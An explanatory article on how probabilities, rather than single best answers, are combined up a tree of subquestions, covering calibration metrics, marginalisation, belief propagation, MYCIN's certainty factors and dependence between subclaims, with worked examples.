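# Passing probabilities instead of bare answers up a tree of subquestions

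## What is lost when a subquestion returns only its best answer?

A hard question often becomes manageable when someone splits it into smaller questions, answers those separately and combines the results. Any of the smaller questions may be split again, so the questions form a *subanswer tree*. Each question is a node. The original question is the root, and a node that is not split further is a leaf. Each parent question is answered using the answers to its children, so the root is answered last. People, search programs and language models can all answer the questions.

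Someone meeting a friend off a train, for example, wants to know which bus to catch. They first need to work out which station the train arrives at, then which bus goes there. The friend's message was vague about the station. In the simplest design, the first subquestion still returns only the most likely station, and the second step looks up the bus as if that station were certain. In this method, called *best-guess passing*, each node passes up only its most likely answer, and the parent treats that answer as true. The alternative is to pass up the uncertainty too, as a probability for each possible station or at least some indication of how likely the answer is to be correct.

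Trees of subquestions interest AI safety researchers because a person who cannot check an AI system's long answer as a whole may still be able to check its parts. The research organisation Ought built a project on this idea. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines the term in its title as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks", and starts from a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of herself, each of whom may get 100 assistants in turn. In its later *Factored Cognition Primer*, Ought wrote that a language model's reasoning is easier to supervise once its steps are explicit. Whether checking the parts amounts to checking the whole answer depends on what information passes between the parts.

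### The loss in numbers

Suppose that, given the friend's message, the right station is A with probability 0.40, B with 0.35 and C with 0.25. The bus map is known to be correct, and it shows that bus X goes to A and bus Y stops at both B and C. Best-guess passing picks A and returns bus X. But B and C together have probability 0.60, so bus Y is the better choice. A traveller who takes bus X will end up at the wrong station three times in five, and the answer "bus X" doesn't show that risk.

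A supervisor who checks this tree one step at a time will find that each step correctly answers its own question, since A is the likeliest station and X is the bus to A. The conclusion is still more likely false than true.

Passing only the best guess does not always change the final answer. When the second step is certain, the answer changes only if the best guess has less than half of the probability and at least two of its rivals lead to the same final answer. If B and C had separate buses, X would remain the best choice at 0.40. Passing only the best guess would then return the best available answer, but without showing that it is probably wrong.

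Passing probabilities up could give a better answer at the root, a more accurate probability for that answer, or both. If the first step's probabilities were 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, both methods would return bus X, but only passing probabilities would attach 0.70 to it. The other method would attach no probability, which a reader will tend to take for certainty. If the true probabilities are the original ones but the first node gives 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, the root correctly returns Y, but with a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.60.

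Statisticians know the second problem from data analysis. Lipman and Rodriguez (2024) observe in *On Data Analysis Pipelines and Modular Bayesian Modeling* that the most common practice is to take point estimates from an earlier stage and treat them as known quantities later, which is likely to understate the uncertainty of the final estimate. *PASC* (2026) addresses only this problem, in pipelines that find names in a text, link each name to an entry in a reference work and assign it a type. The method corrects the confidence reported for the pipeline's output as a whole, but does not fix wrong outputs.

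A subquestion can instead return a short list of answers, though this can still lose small possibilities that would have added up. *Cascaded Markov Models*, a paper on analysing sentences layer by layer, passes on every hypothesis whose probability is at least the best one's divided by a fixed threshold, along with the probabilities themselves. In the station example, a threshold of 2 puts the cut-off at 0.20, so all three stations survive and Y wins. A threshold of 1.5 raises the cut-off to about 0.27, which drops C, and X wins again by 0.40 to 0.35.

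### Pipelines that drop the doubt

The problem is older than language models. In 1973, the psychologists Gettys, Kelly and Peterson published *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference*. In language processing, *Solving the problem of cascading errors* traces the poor end-to-end performance of systems for tasks such as question answering to a "greedy 1-best pipeline architecture", in which errors propagate and compound at each stage. The paper instead models the pipeline as a Bayesian network, a graph of uncertain variables linked by probabilities, and looks for the best labelling of the whole.

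A modern example is *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a 2023 study by Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic. In the study, a language model answers multiple-choice questions by "factored decomposition". The model first writes a list of subquestions. It then answers each one in a separate context that does not contain the original question, and copies the answers into any later subquestions that depend on them. Finally, a recomposition prompt shows the model the original question along with all the subquestions and subanswers. For "Could Scooby Doo fit in a kangaroo pouch?" the subquestions ask what kind of animal Scooby Doo is, how big a Great Dane is and how big the pouch is.

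The pipeline passes no confidence at any stage. Subanswers come back as text, and the instructions that Radhakrishnan and colleagues print allow for doubt only by telling the model to answer "Unknown" if it cannot make even a reasonable guess. The recomposition instructions describe the subanswers as "carefully selected for their correctness and accuracy" and ask the model to defer to them on all matters, and a scripted reply in the model's voice adds that they are "definitely correct". A subanswer that deserves 40 per cent confidence therefore looks the same at the root as one that deserves 99. This matters in cases like the three stations, though hardly at all for Scooby Doo. A Great Dane stands about 32 to 36 inches tall and the pouch is about 12 inches deep, so either figure could be well off without changing the answer.

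The researchers had the root defer to its subanswers because they wanted the model's written reasoning to drive its answer. By that measure the design worked. When they planted a mistake in one step, the final answer changed 33.6 per cent of the time under factored decomposition, against 9.6 per cent under ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But the more the root relies on its subanswers, the more a bad one hurts its accuracy. Factored decomposition got 81.8 per cent of 1,200 questions right, against 86.0 per cent for step-by-step reasoning. The study can't show whether the missing doubt caused that gap, because it didn't test a version that passed confidence up, and its separate contexts removed other things too.

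In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran maths problems through pipelines of several language-model calls and changed only whether the later stages could still see the original problem. One model, gemma-3-12B, solved 15.0 per cent of a set of problems when each later stage read only the previous stage's output, and 55.5 per cent when every stage also saw the problem. In a control on a second problem set, padding of similar length with the problem's words blanked out recovered none of the lost accuracy. The later stages were missing the content of the problem, which is a different loss from the loss of doubt. A probability attached to a summary cannot restore a relationship that the summary left out. An experiment on passing confidence up a tree therefore has to hold fixed what each node can read, or it will mix the two losses.

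Doubt can also be lost after it has been collected. In an experiment on claims about film reviews, Ought (2020) showed each judge a single step of an argument, such as one subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and asked for a probability from 0 to 100 per cent. At least four people judged each step. The researchers then took a chosen percentile of each step's judgments, compared it with a threshold and marked the step valid or invalid. A claim counted as true only if every step was valid. At a threshold of 50 per cent, an argument whose steps all score 60 gets the same verdict as one whose steps all score 99. Accuracy also varied with the cut-offs, and was 0.67, 0.59 and 0.55 under three reported settings for the same 49 arguments. The judges disagreed widely, so some of that instability would probably have remained under any rule.

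### Confidence, probability and calibration

*Confidence* is any score a node attaches to an answer. It is a probability only if whoever produces it intends it as one, so that it makes sense to test it against outcomes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three sources of confidence in a language model: the probabilities the model computes for the words of its answer, a figure it states when asked (*verbalised confidence*), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. These sources can conflict within a single model.

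*Calibration* is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. If a calibrated node gives each of a set of answers a probability of 0.8, 80 per cent of them are correct. Calibration can be judged only over many answers. The table compares three invented nodes that give the same ten answers, seven of them correct, and differ only in their stated confidence.

| | Outcome | Varied node | Constant node | Inflated node |
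|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 1–6 | correct | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Answer 7 | correct | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Answers 8–10 | wrong | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| ECE (0 is best) | | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| AUROC (0.5 is guessing) | | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

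ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N the number overall. The varied node has six answers at 0.90, all correct, for a gap of 0.10, and four at 0.30, of which one is correct, for a gap of 0.05. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The value depends on the grouping. Put all ten answers into one group and the same node scores 0.04, though nothing about it has changed.

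The constant node has the best ECE of the three. It reports 0.70 every time and is right 70 per cent of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities are useless for telling good answers from bad. A parent that receives 0.70 from every child can't use those numbers to decide which child's evidence to prefer or which child to check again. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use this same forecaster to separate calibration from accuracy, and *CALIBER* (2026) warns that a model can look well calibrated just by reporting its average accuracy for every item.

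The constant node lacks *discrimination*, which is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. The varied node's answers form 21 such pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 18 of them, and the other 3 are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives 19.5 / 21, or 0.93. Every pair from the constant node is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. The inflated node ranks the answers exactly as the varied node does, so it has the same AUROC, even though it gives 0.85 to a group of answers of which only a quarter are correct.

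The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Both faults raise it. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. The uncertainty term comes from the questions and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three nodes. Poor calibration adds to this, and resolution, which is how far the success rates of a node's confidence groups lie from the overall average, subtracts from it. The varied node adds 0.007 for calibration and subtracts 0.135 for resolution, which gives a score of 0.082. The constant node adds and subtracts nothing, so its score is 0.21. The inflated node also subtracts 0.135 for resolution but adds about 0.146 for calibration. Its score is therefore about 0.221, slightly worse than that of the constant node, which gives every answer the same confidence.

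A tree needs calibration to choose the right answer as well as to state its confidence truthfully. Discrimination alone is not enough, because the choice can depend on the size of the probabilities as well as their order. In the station example, knowing that A is more likely than B, and B more likely than C, does not settle whether B and C together outweigh A. They do if the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, but not if they are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. A builder therefore has to know whether a model's probabilities are sound before adding them up, but model developers rarely publish that information. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

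## What rules turn the children's probabilities into the parent's?

Suppose for now that the probabilities each node passes up are sound. The parent's probability then follows from one general rule, *marginalisation*. List every combination of answers the children could have. For each combination, take the probability that the parent is true if that combination holds, multiply it by the probability of the combination, and add up the results:

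P(parent) = Σ P(parent | combination) × P(combination)

The bar means "given". The station example had a single child with three possible answers. According to the bus map, bus Y had a probability of 0 given station A and 1 given station B or C, so its total probability was 0 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.35 + 1 × 0.25 = 0.60. Best-guess passing keeps one term of this sum and sets the probability of that term's combination of answers to 1.

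*BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule with a language model. In one example, the decision is whether to build a vehicle charging station at a given site. The model lists factors that could affect the decision, each with a set of possible values, and then judges which values the description of the site implies. For each combination of values, the method multiplies the probability of building given that combination by the probability of the combination given the description. It then sums these products to get the probability of building. Six factors with two values each make 64 terms. Feng and colleagues assume that the factors are independent given the description, so they can get the probability of a combination by multiplying the probabilities of its values. Marginalisation doesn't require independence, but assuming it is the simplest way to get the probability of each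 combination from questions answered separately.

### One tree, worked through

A teacher wants to know whether a school trip can go ahead. The trip needs a minibus (A) and a first-aider (B), and only two colleagues have the training, Carla (C) and Dan (D). The root therefore holds if A and B both hold, and B holds if C or D does. The leaves return P(A) = 0.9, P(C) = 0.7 and P(D) = 0.6. If the three leaves are independent, the eight combinations have these probabilities:

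| Minibus (A) | Carla (C) | Dan (D) | Probability | Trip possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.378 | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 0.252 | yes |
| yes | no | yes | 0.162 | yes |
| yes | no | no | 0.108 | no |
| no | yes | yes | 0.042 | no |
| no | yes | no | 0.028 | no |
| no | no | yes | 0.018 | no |
| no | no | no | 0.012 | no |

The three rows in which the trip can go ahead add up to 0.792.

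If the children are independent, two shortcuts give the same result without the table. When all the children must hold, only one combination makes the parent true, so the parent's probability is the product of the children's probabilities. When at least one child must hold, the parent is false only if every child fails, so its probability is one minus the product of the children's chances of failing. The second rule gives 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88 for the first-aider, and the first rule then gives 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.792 for the trip. Each step uses only the probabilities of a node's own children, so the tree can be worked out one node at a time.

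So far the links have been certain, so a trip with a minibus and a first-aider always goes ahead. Suppose instead that the head teacher approves only 95 per cent of trips that have both, and that 5 per cent of trips without both go ahead in some other way, for example by train with a hired nurse. The general rule then has two terms, 0.95 × 0.792 + 0.05 × 0.208, which come to 0.763. The first term is the strength of the link times the strength of the evidence, and the second covers cases where the child is false but the parent is true for other reasons. Leaving out the second term makes little difference here, giving 0.752, but it can matter a lot when the child is unlikely. If a child has probability 0.1, and the parent is true 90 per cent of the time with it and 40 per cent of the time without it, the parent has probability 0.45, but the first term alone is 0.09.

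Each child's link to the parent can also be uncertain. Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, lists a few standard patterns for this, including the "noisy OR", in which any one of several factors is likely to bring about the effect. Suppose that, if free, Carla agrees to come with probability 0.9 and Dan with probability 0.8. Carla then supplies a first-aider with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and Dan with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The chance of having at least one first-aider falls from 0.88 to 0.81, and the trip's probability falls from 0.79 to 0.73. Pearl likes such patterns because they require fewer numbers. A node with k yes-or-no children needs in principle a table of 2^k conditional probabilities, while a noisy OR needs only about k numbers.

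### Minimum and average

Some systems use simpler rules. One takes the minimum of the children's probabilities when all the children must hold and the maximum when one is enough. Another always takes the average.

| Rule | First-aider (B) | Trip (root) | Exact when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, and one minus the product of the complements | 0.88 | 0.792 | the children are independent |
| Minimum, and maximum | 0.70 | 0.70 | the less likely child holds only when the more likely one does |
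| Average | 0.65 | 0.775 | the children are rival estimates of one quantity, each equally likely to be the right one |

The second rule would be exact if Dan were free only on days when Carla was, and if both were busy whenever the minibus was. Dan would then add nothing to the chance of having a first-aider. When the children are in fact independent, the minimum is too high and the maximum too low, and in this tree the two errors partly cancel. In a tree where everything must hold they have nothing to cancel against: ten independent conditions at 0.9 each have a minimum of 0.9 and a joint probability of 0.35. (Other kinds of dependence give other values again, which the next section takes up.)

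The average is only 0.017 away from the product here, but that is luck. If the minibus has broken down, P(A) = 0 and the trip is off. The product and the minimum both return 0, but the average returns 0.325, half of the first-aider's 0.65. This error gets worse as the number of parts grows. With nine necessary parts at 0.95 and a tenth at 0.05, the average is 0.86 and the product is 0.03. Even the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product, is 0.71.

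King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, reject averages on this ground. Their method estimates whether an AI agent has completed a task by splitting that claim into subclaims that must all hold, scoring each leaf separately and multiplying the scores. They point out that an average need not fall when someone adds another necessary condition, although each new way to fail ought to lower the probability of success or at best leave it unchanged. (The product was also the best calibrated of the rules they tested that need no training data.)

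Multiplying probabilities can give results that look too low at first. In one of King and colleagues' cases, an agent had to enrol an employee in health insurance by opening a case, setting its status, linking a survey task and notifying the employee. The leaves for these steps scored between 0.93 and 0.96, and together they gave 0.71 for the main objective. Claims about data integrity and company policy lowered the root to 0.58, not much better than an even chance, although no single leaf looked worrying.

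The product is also very sensitive to one bad leaf. In a second case, the agent tried to save a support case with a status that the system did not accept, then corrected it and finished the task. The graph recorded the mistake but not the correction. The policy leaf scored 0.10, which pulled the root down to 0.08 even though two other leaves scored 0.95 and 0.93 and the task had succeeded. The average of the three leaves, 0.66, would have been closer to the truth, but it would have been the same if the agent had never fixed its mistake. The error is better repaired in the leaf itself. King and colleagues likewise point out that a user of their graph can trace the low score to one claim and one cited step, and overrule it.

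The choice between product and minimum also affects the confidences a model learns when it is trained through the rule. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model states a confidence for each claim in its answer, but the training data mark only the final outcome as right or wrong. The paper gives the example of a wrong answer with ten steps, each at 80 per cent. The product is 11 per cent, which is a reasonable confidence for a wrong answer, so training has little to correct and the ten steps can stay overconfident. Under the minimum rule, the weakest step would have to drop to 11 per cent to give the same total. A tree trained with the product rule may therefore be calibrated at the root but misleading at the leaves, which would make the leaves a poor guide for a person trying to find the faulty step.

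Averaging is appropriate when several nodes answer the *same* question. If two people give the minibus probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and each is equally likely to be the one with the right information, then marginalising over who is right gives 0.8. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) contrasts this rule, called linear pooling, with logarithmic and product-based pooling. An average can never exceed its highest input, whereas product-based pooling raises confidence when several sources support the same answer, which is reasonable if the sources have seen different evidence.

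### Parts and evidence

The product rule in the school-trip tree and product-based pooling both multiply, but adding supporting children lowers confidence in the parent under the product rule and raises it under pooling. This is because the children in the school-trip tree are *parts* of the parent, while the children in pooling are *evidence* for it. The trip can't happen without both a minibus and a first-aider, whereas a disease may be present whatever a medical test shows.

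Take two children that each have the number 0.7. If they are independent parts, the parent has probability 0.49. If each is a piece of evidence that would on its own raise a hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.7, the two together raise it to

(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.84

This formula assumes even odds at the start and evidence that does not overlap. Feng and colleagues use it inside their sum to calculate the probability of building at a site for each combination of factor values. With six two-valued factors, they need 12 numbers, one for each value, instead of a table of 64. They fit the 12 numbers to the language model's coarse judgments ("somewhat likely", "very unlikely") on a random sample of combinations. If a tree builder used the rule for parts here, each additional point in favour of a site would make it less likely to be chosen.

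Evidence can itself be in doubt. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a pipe is cracked (H). A scan shows an echo (E) with probability 0.9 if the pipe is cracked and 0.1 if it isn't. The engineer hasn't seen the scan, only a colleague's report that there was an echo, and the colleague reads scans correctly 70 per cent of the time whether there is an echo or not. A report of an echo can come about in two ways, from a real echo read correctly or from a clear scan read wrongly:

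- If the pipe is cracked: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66
- If it is not: 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34

The probability of a crack rises from 0.5 to 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.34) = 0.66. If the engineer treated the report as fact, the probability would rise to 0.90. The scan is good evidence, but its reader is unreliable, so the report is much weaker evidence than the scan itself.

The "70 per cent" in this example is the reliability of the report. It equals the probability that there was an echo when the odds of a crack are even, but differs from it when cracks are rarer. If only one pipe in five is cracked, 26 per cent of all scans show an echo, and many reports of an echo are misreadings of clear scans. After such a report, the probability of a real echo is 0.45 and the probability of a crack is 0.33. An engineer who took 0.70 as the probability of an echo would put the probability of a crack at 0.49.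 To use even an honestly reported number correctly, the parent has to know whether it is a probability for the child's answer, with the background rate already counted in, or a measure of how well the observations fit each possible answer.

### Belief propagation: what to pass up when children are evidence

Belief propagation passes up a *likelihood*, which is how probable the observations below a node would be under each possible answer to its parent, so the background rate enters only once, at the root. The computer scientist Judea Pearl published the method for trees in 1982, in *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines*. He was arguing against the view that a practical reasoning program had to bend the laws of probability. Most programs of the time did use improvised rules.

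Pearl's 1986 paper illustrates the method with a murder trial that has three suspects and a weapon with fingerprints on it. The probability that the killer was the last person to hold the weapon is 0.80, and it is 0.10 for each of the other two suspects. A laboratory examiner compares the prints with each suspect's and reports likelihoods of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. These can add up to more than 1, unlike probabilities for three rival answers, because the examiner can judge each suspect's match separately.

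The upward pass goes as follows.

1. Each leaf starts with a list of likelihoods, one for each of its possible answers. A direct observation gives 1 to the answer observed and 0 to the rest. A leaf with no observation has 1 everywhere, which leaves the later products unchanged.
2. Each node converts its list into the terms of its parent's question. For each possible answer to the parent, it multiplies every entry in its own list by the probability of that entry's answer given the parent's, and adds up the results. This is marginalisation again. For the first suspect as killer, the sum is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.75. For the other two it is 0.61 and 0.54.
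3. The parent multiplies the lists from all its children, entry by entry, and sends the product up in the same way.
4. The root multiplies its final list by the prior probabilities, those that held before any of the evidence came in, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

If the three suspects were equally likely initially, the laboratory report leaves them at 0.39, 0.32 and 0.28. Passing up only the best guess would treat the prints as established to be the first suspect's and put him at 0.80. Pearl also supposes a second, independent laboratory that reports 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90. Multiplying the two reports gives 0.24, 0.30 and 0.45 for the owner of the prints. Passing those up to the question of who the killer is gives 0.27, 0.31 and 0.42, which puts the third suspect ahead. If each laboratory passed up only its best guess, one would name the first suspect and the other the third, and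 there would be no way to choose between them at the root.

Multiplying the children's lists requires that the children be independent *given the parent's answer*. This condition neither implies plain independence nor follows from it. The two laboratories will tend to agree because both examine the same prints, but they meet the condition if, once we know whose prints they are, one laboratory's reading gives no further information about the other's. In the school-trip tree, Carla and Dan are free or busy independently, but they fail the condition because once we know there is a first-aider, learning that Carla is busy means it must be Dan.

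For a tree that meets this condition, Pearl proves that the local steps give exactly the same probabilities as the full calculation over all combinations, and do so in a single pass. The complete scheme also sends messages down the tree so that every node's probability reflects all the evidence, but the upward messages are enough to answer the root question. Even a two-way update takes little computation. A node with n possible answers and m children needs 2n² + mn + 2n multiplications, or 16 for a yes-or-no question with two children.

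In the school-trip tree the influence runs the other way, from the children to the parent, so several causes meet in one node. Kim and Pearl's *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* extends the scheme to cover this. The children pass up ordinary probabilities, and the parent combines them with its table or one of the shortcuts. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 become 0.88, and 0.9 and 0.88 become 0.792. Pearl shows that these local steps stay exact as long as only one path connects any two nodes. A tree can mix the two kinds of link. Carla's 0.7 might come from evidence, such as a half-remembered conversation about her plans, which her node would combine by likelihoods before passing its probability up as a part.

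### When there are too many combinations

With q yes-or-no subanswers there are 2^q combinations, so ten subanswers make 1,024 and twenty make 1,048,576. Sixteen leaves directly under the root need a table of 65,536 rows, one for each combination. Splitting the question into stages can greatly reduce the number of rows. If the same leaves can be grouped in pairs, the pairs in pairs, and so on up to the root, there are 15 parent nodes with four rows each, for a total of 60 rows.

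But even a small table can take a lot of computation with a language model, because each row may need another call. For example, the model may have to be asked which bus to take if the station is A, and again if it is B. The possible answers may also be free text, with no complete list to sum over. Two common methods reduce this work.

The first is to keep only the *k* best answers from each child, together with their probabilities. A parent with four children and three answers from each has 81 combinations to consider, however many answers the children started with. But the trip goes ahead in all three of the likeliest rows of the school-trip table, so if the builder keeps only those rows and rescales them to add up to 1, the root comes out as certain. It is better to record the missing probability. The trip's probability is then at least 0.792, with the remaining 0.208 unexamined. Adding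 the fourth row, in which the trip fails, narrows the range to between 0.792 and 0.892.

Searching for the single most likely *combination* can give a different answer. In the station example, it would return station A with bus X, because it doesn't add the probabilities of the two combinations that end in bus Y.

The second way is to *sample*. Each run draws a fresh answer from each leaf according to its probabilities, works up through the tree as if those answers were certain, and records the answer at the root. The share of runs that end in a given answer estimates that answer's probability. For the school trip, 100 runs would give a figure near 0.79 with a standard error of 0.04, and 10,000 runs would bring the error down to 0.004. The error depends on the number of runs and not on the number of combinations, so sampling is most useful in large trees and unnecessary with only eight combinations.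 It also suits free-text answers, since each step handles one definite answer at a time, just as it would under best-guess passing. However, sampling can miss rare outcomes. An answer with a probability of 1 per cent fails to appear in 100 runs more than a third of the time.

Jenny Finkel, Christopher Manning and Andrew Ng applied sampling to language-processing pipelines in their 2006 paper *Solving the problem of cascading errors*. They treated each stage of the pipeline as a variable in a Bayesian network. To find the most likely output of the last stage, each run samples a complete annotation from one stage and passes it to the next. They tested this on labelling who did what to whom in a sentence and on deciding whether one text implies another, and reported better results on both than from a pipeline that passes on single best annotations. The design is attractive because existing stages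 only have to produce samples instead of their top answers. The comparison measured how often the final output was right, so it is evidence about choosing an answer at the root, but little evidence about whether the share of runs giving each answer is a reliable probability.

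## When does combining probabilities node by node give the wrong result?

Suppose two subclaims rest on the same document, which is reliable with probability 0.8. Both subclaims are true if the document is reliable and false if it isn't, so each has probability 0.8, and both leaves report that correctly. The error comes from combining the two figures as if the subclaims were independent. A parent that needs both subclaims has probability 0.8, because they are either both true or both false, but the product rule gives 0.64. A parent that needs only one of them also has probability 0.8, but the rule for independent children gives 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96.

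The product is too low and the result of the rule for "at least one" is too high, so a builder can't correct the error by lowering every result a little. The error also grows with the number of subclaims. With five subclaims resting on the document, the product falls to 0.33 and the rule for "at least one" gives 0.9997, though the right answer is 0.8 in both cases.

Evidence can mislead in the same way. Suppose two reports would each, on its own, raise a hypothesis from even odds to a probability of 0.8. If they are independent, together they raise it to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. But if the second reporter only repeated the first, the probability should stay at 0.8. Treating the reports as independent would then count the same evidence twice, and adding a third copy would raise the result to 0.98. The parent can't detect this double counting from the numbers, since it receives 0.8 twice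 either way.

### What the numbers alone can establish

The children's probabilities do at least set limits on the parent's. These limits are called the *Fréchet bounds*, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For two claims A and B they are:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B))

The probability that two claims are both true can't exceed the probability of the less likely one, which gives the upper limit for "and". The lower limit comes from the case where the two claims are never both false, so their chances of being false add up.

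In the school-trip tree, the minibus had probability 0.9, Carla 0.7 and Dan 0.6, and assuming independence gave the trip a probability of 0.792. Without that assumption, the chance that Carla or Dan is free lies between 0.7 and 1. The trip also needs the minibus, so its probability lies between 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6 and 0.9. It is 0.6 if Dan is free only when Carla is and the minibus breaks down only on days when Carla is free. It is 0.9 if Carla and Dan are never both busy on a day when the minibus runs.

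Knowing the direction of the dependence narrows the range a little. If learning that some leaves are true never makes the others less likely, the range shrinks to between 0.63 and 0.88. Without that assumption, the bounds are most useful when each condition is nearly certain. Ten necessary conditions at 0.99 each put the parent between 0.90 and 0.99, but ten at 0.9 put it anywhere between 0 and 0.9.

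### What MYCIN's rules left out

The builders of early expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules supplied by specialists, met this problem in practice. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, helped doctors identify bacterial infections. Each of its rules linked evidence to a hypothesis and had a *certainty factor* between −1 and 1, which represented how much the evidence should change belief in the hypothesis. When two rules supported the same hypothesis with factors x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y − xy. Its creators, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, defended the factors by showing that the program performed as well as experts.

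In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, first presented in 1985, Heckerman (2013) worked out what the formula assumes. How far a piece of evidence should change someone's belief generally depends on what they already know. MYCIN's creators left out this dependence so that each rule would stand alone. Heckerman shows that this is consistent with probability theory only if the pieces of evidence are independent both given that the hypothesis is true and given that it is false.

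On one of his interpretations, a report that raises a hypothesis's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 has a certainty factor of 0.6. MYCIN's formula combines two such reports into a factor of 0.84, which corresponds to a probability of 0.92. The program would give the same result even if one report were a copy of the other.

The independence assumption can also fail when there are more than two rival hypotheses. In Pearl's murder trial, the fingerprints and another clue might be independent given each suspect's guilt. But if the first suspect is innocent, a clue that clears the second points to the third, which changes what the prints should look like. Heckerman concludes that certainty factors can't handle a set of three or more exclusive hypotheses.

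Heckerman also found faults unrelated to shared sources. Under MYCIN's original definition of the factors, the order of the evidence could change the result. Starting from a probability of 0.4, a factor of 0.7 followed by one of −0.5 gives 0.41, while the reverse order gives 0.76. MYCIN also left out the effect of an intermediate claim being probably false, which is the second term of the sum over the child's possible answers. In Heckerman's example, liking solo backpacking is evidence against being an extrovert, and extroverts are more likely to do social work. MYCIN's formula leaves the belief that the person does social work unchanged, while Heckerman's formula, with a factor of −0.4 for non-extroverts, lowers it by 0.2.

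MYCIN's formula for combining two rules that support one hypothesis can be given an exact probabilistic meaning, and its results usually differ by only a few per cent from those of the formula Heckerman preferred. But MYCIN's rules did not form a tree, so evidence could reach a hypothesis by several paths, and the designers had to add improvised procedures for those cases.

### Local rules and whole models

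In his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, Pearl distinguished two kinds of system. Rule-by-rule systems, which he called extensional, calculate the certainty of a compound claim from the certainties of its parts. Whole-model systems, which he called intensional, assign probabilities to complete states of affairs and calculate the probability of any claim from those. The school trip's table of eight combinations is a whole model, and working up the same tree one node at a time is a rule-by-rule calculation. Rule-by-rule systems need little computation but can be wrong, while whole-model systems are right about whatever they model but can require a great deal of computation. Belief propagation is both fast and exact only when its independence conditions hold.

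Nilesh Dalvi and Dan Suciu answered a precise form of the question of when local steps are enough for databases in *Efficient Query Evaluation on Probabilistic Databases* (2004) and later papers. In the databases they study, each row is true with its own probability, independently of the other rows. Two intermediate results can still be dependent if they use the same row.

For example, suppose Carla is free with probability 0.7 and has two first-aid certificates, each still valid with probability 0.5. The question is whether she is free *and* has a valid certificate. One tree splits the question by certificate. "Carla is free and the first certificate is valid" has probability 0.35, and so does the same claim about the second. Combining these as independent alternatives gives 1 − 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.58, which is wrong because both branches depend on whether Carla is free. Another tree, with the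 same leaves and the same two rules, combines the certificates first to get 0.75, then multiplies by 0.7 to get the exact answer, 0.525.

Some questions have no such split. Suppose the school asks whether any free colleague is trained for any activity that is going ahead, and several colleagues are each trained for several activities. Grouping by colleague uses each activity's probability in several branches, and grouping by activity does the same with each colleague's probability. Dalvi and Suciu proved that, for queries that join tables without using any table twice, either some order of local steps gives the exact probability in time polynomial in the size of the database, or the exact calculation is #P-hard. Nobody knows a fast general method for #P-hard counting problems, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

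Reorganising the split into subquestions therefore sometimes removes the error without extra computation, so it is worth trying before more elaborate methods. The hardness result applies to exact answers on large inputs. Sampling can still give an estimate, as long as each run draws an answer for each leaf once and reuses it wherever that leaf appears.

### When the split does not match its parent

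So far the children have always determined the parent's answer. King and colleagues explicitly require this in their trees of necessary conditions, where a parent must be true exactly when all its children are. They prove that if every split meets this requirement, the root is true exactly when all the leaves are, even if some leaves overlap or repeat each other, so overlap distorts only the probability. But a language model writes the splits, and King and colleagues say nothing guarantees that the splits will meet the requirement.

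A split can leave out a condition. If the trip also needs signed consent forms, which have a 0.8 probability of arriving in time, independently of everything else, the root should be 0.63, but the tree still returns 0.79. Every leaf probability is right, so better calibration wouldn't help. A split can also add a condition that the parent doesn't need. If there is an even chance that the group could take a train when the minibus is unavailable, the probability of having transport is 0.95 instead of 0.9, and the probability of the trip is 0.84 instead of 0.79.

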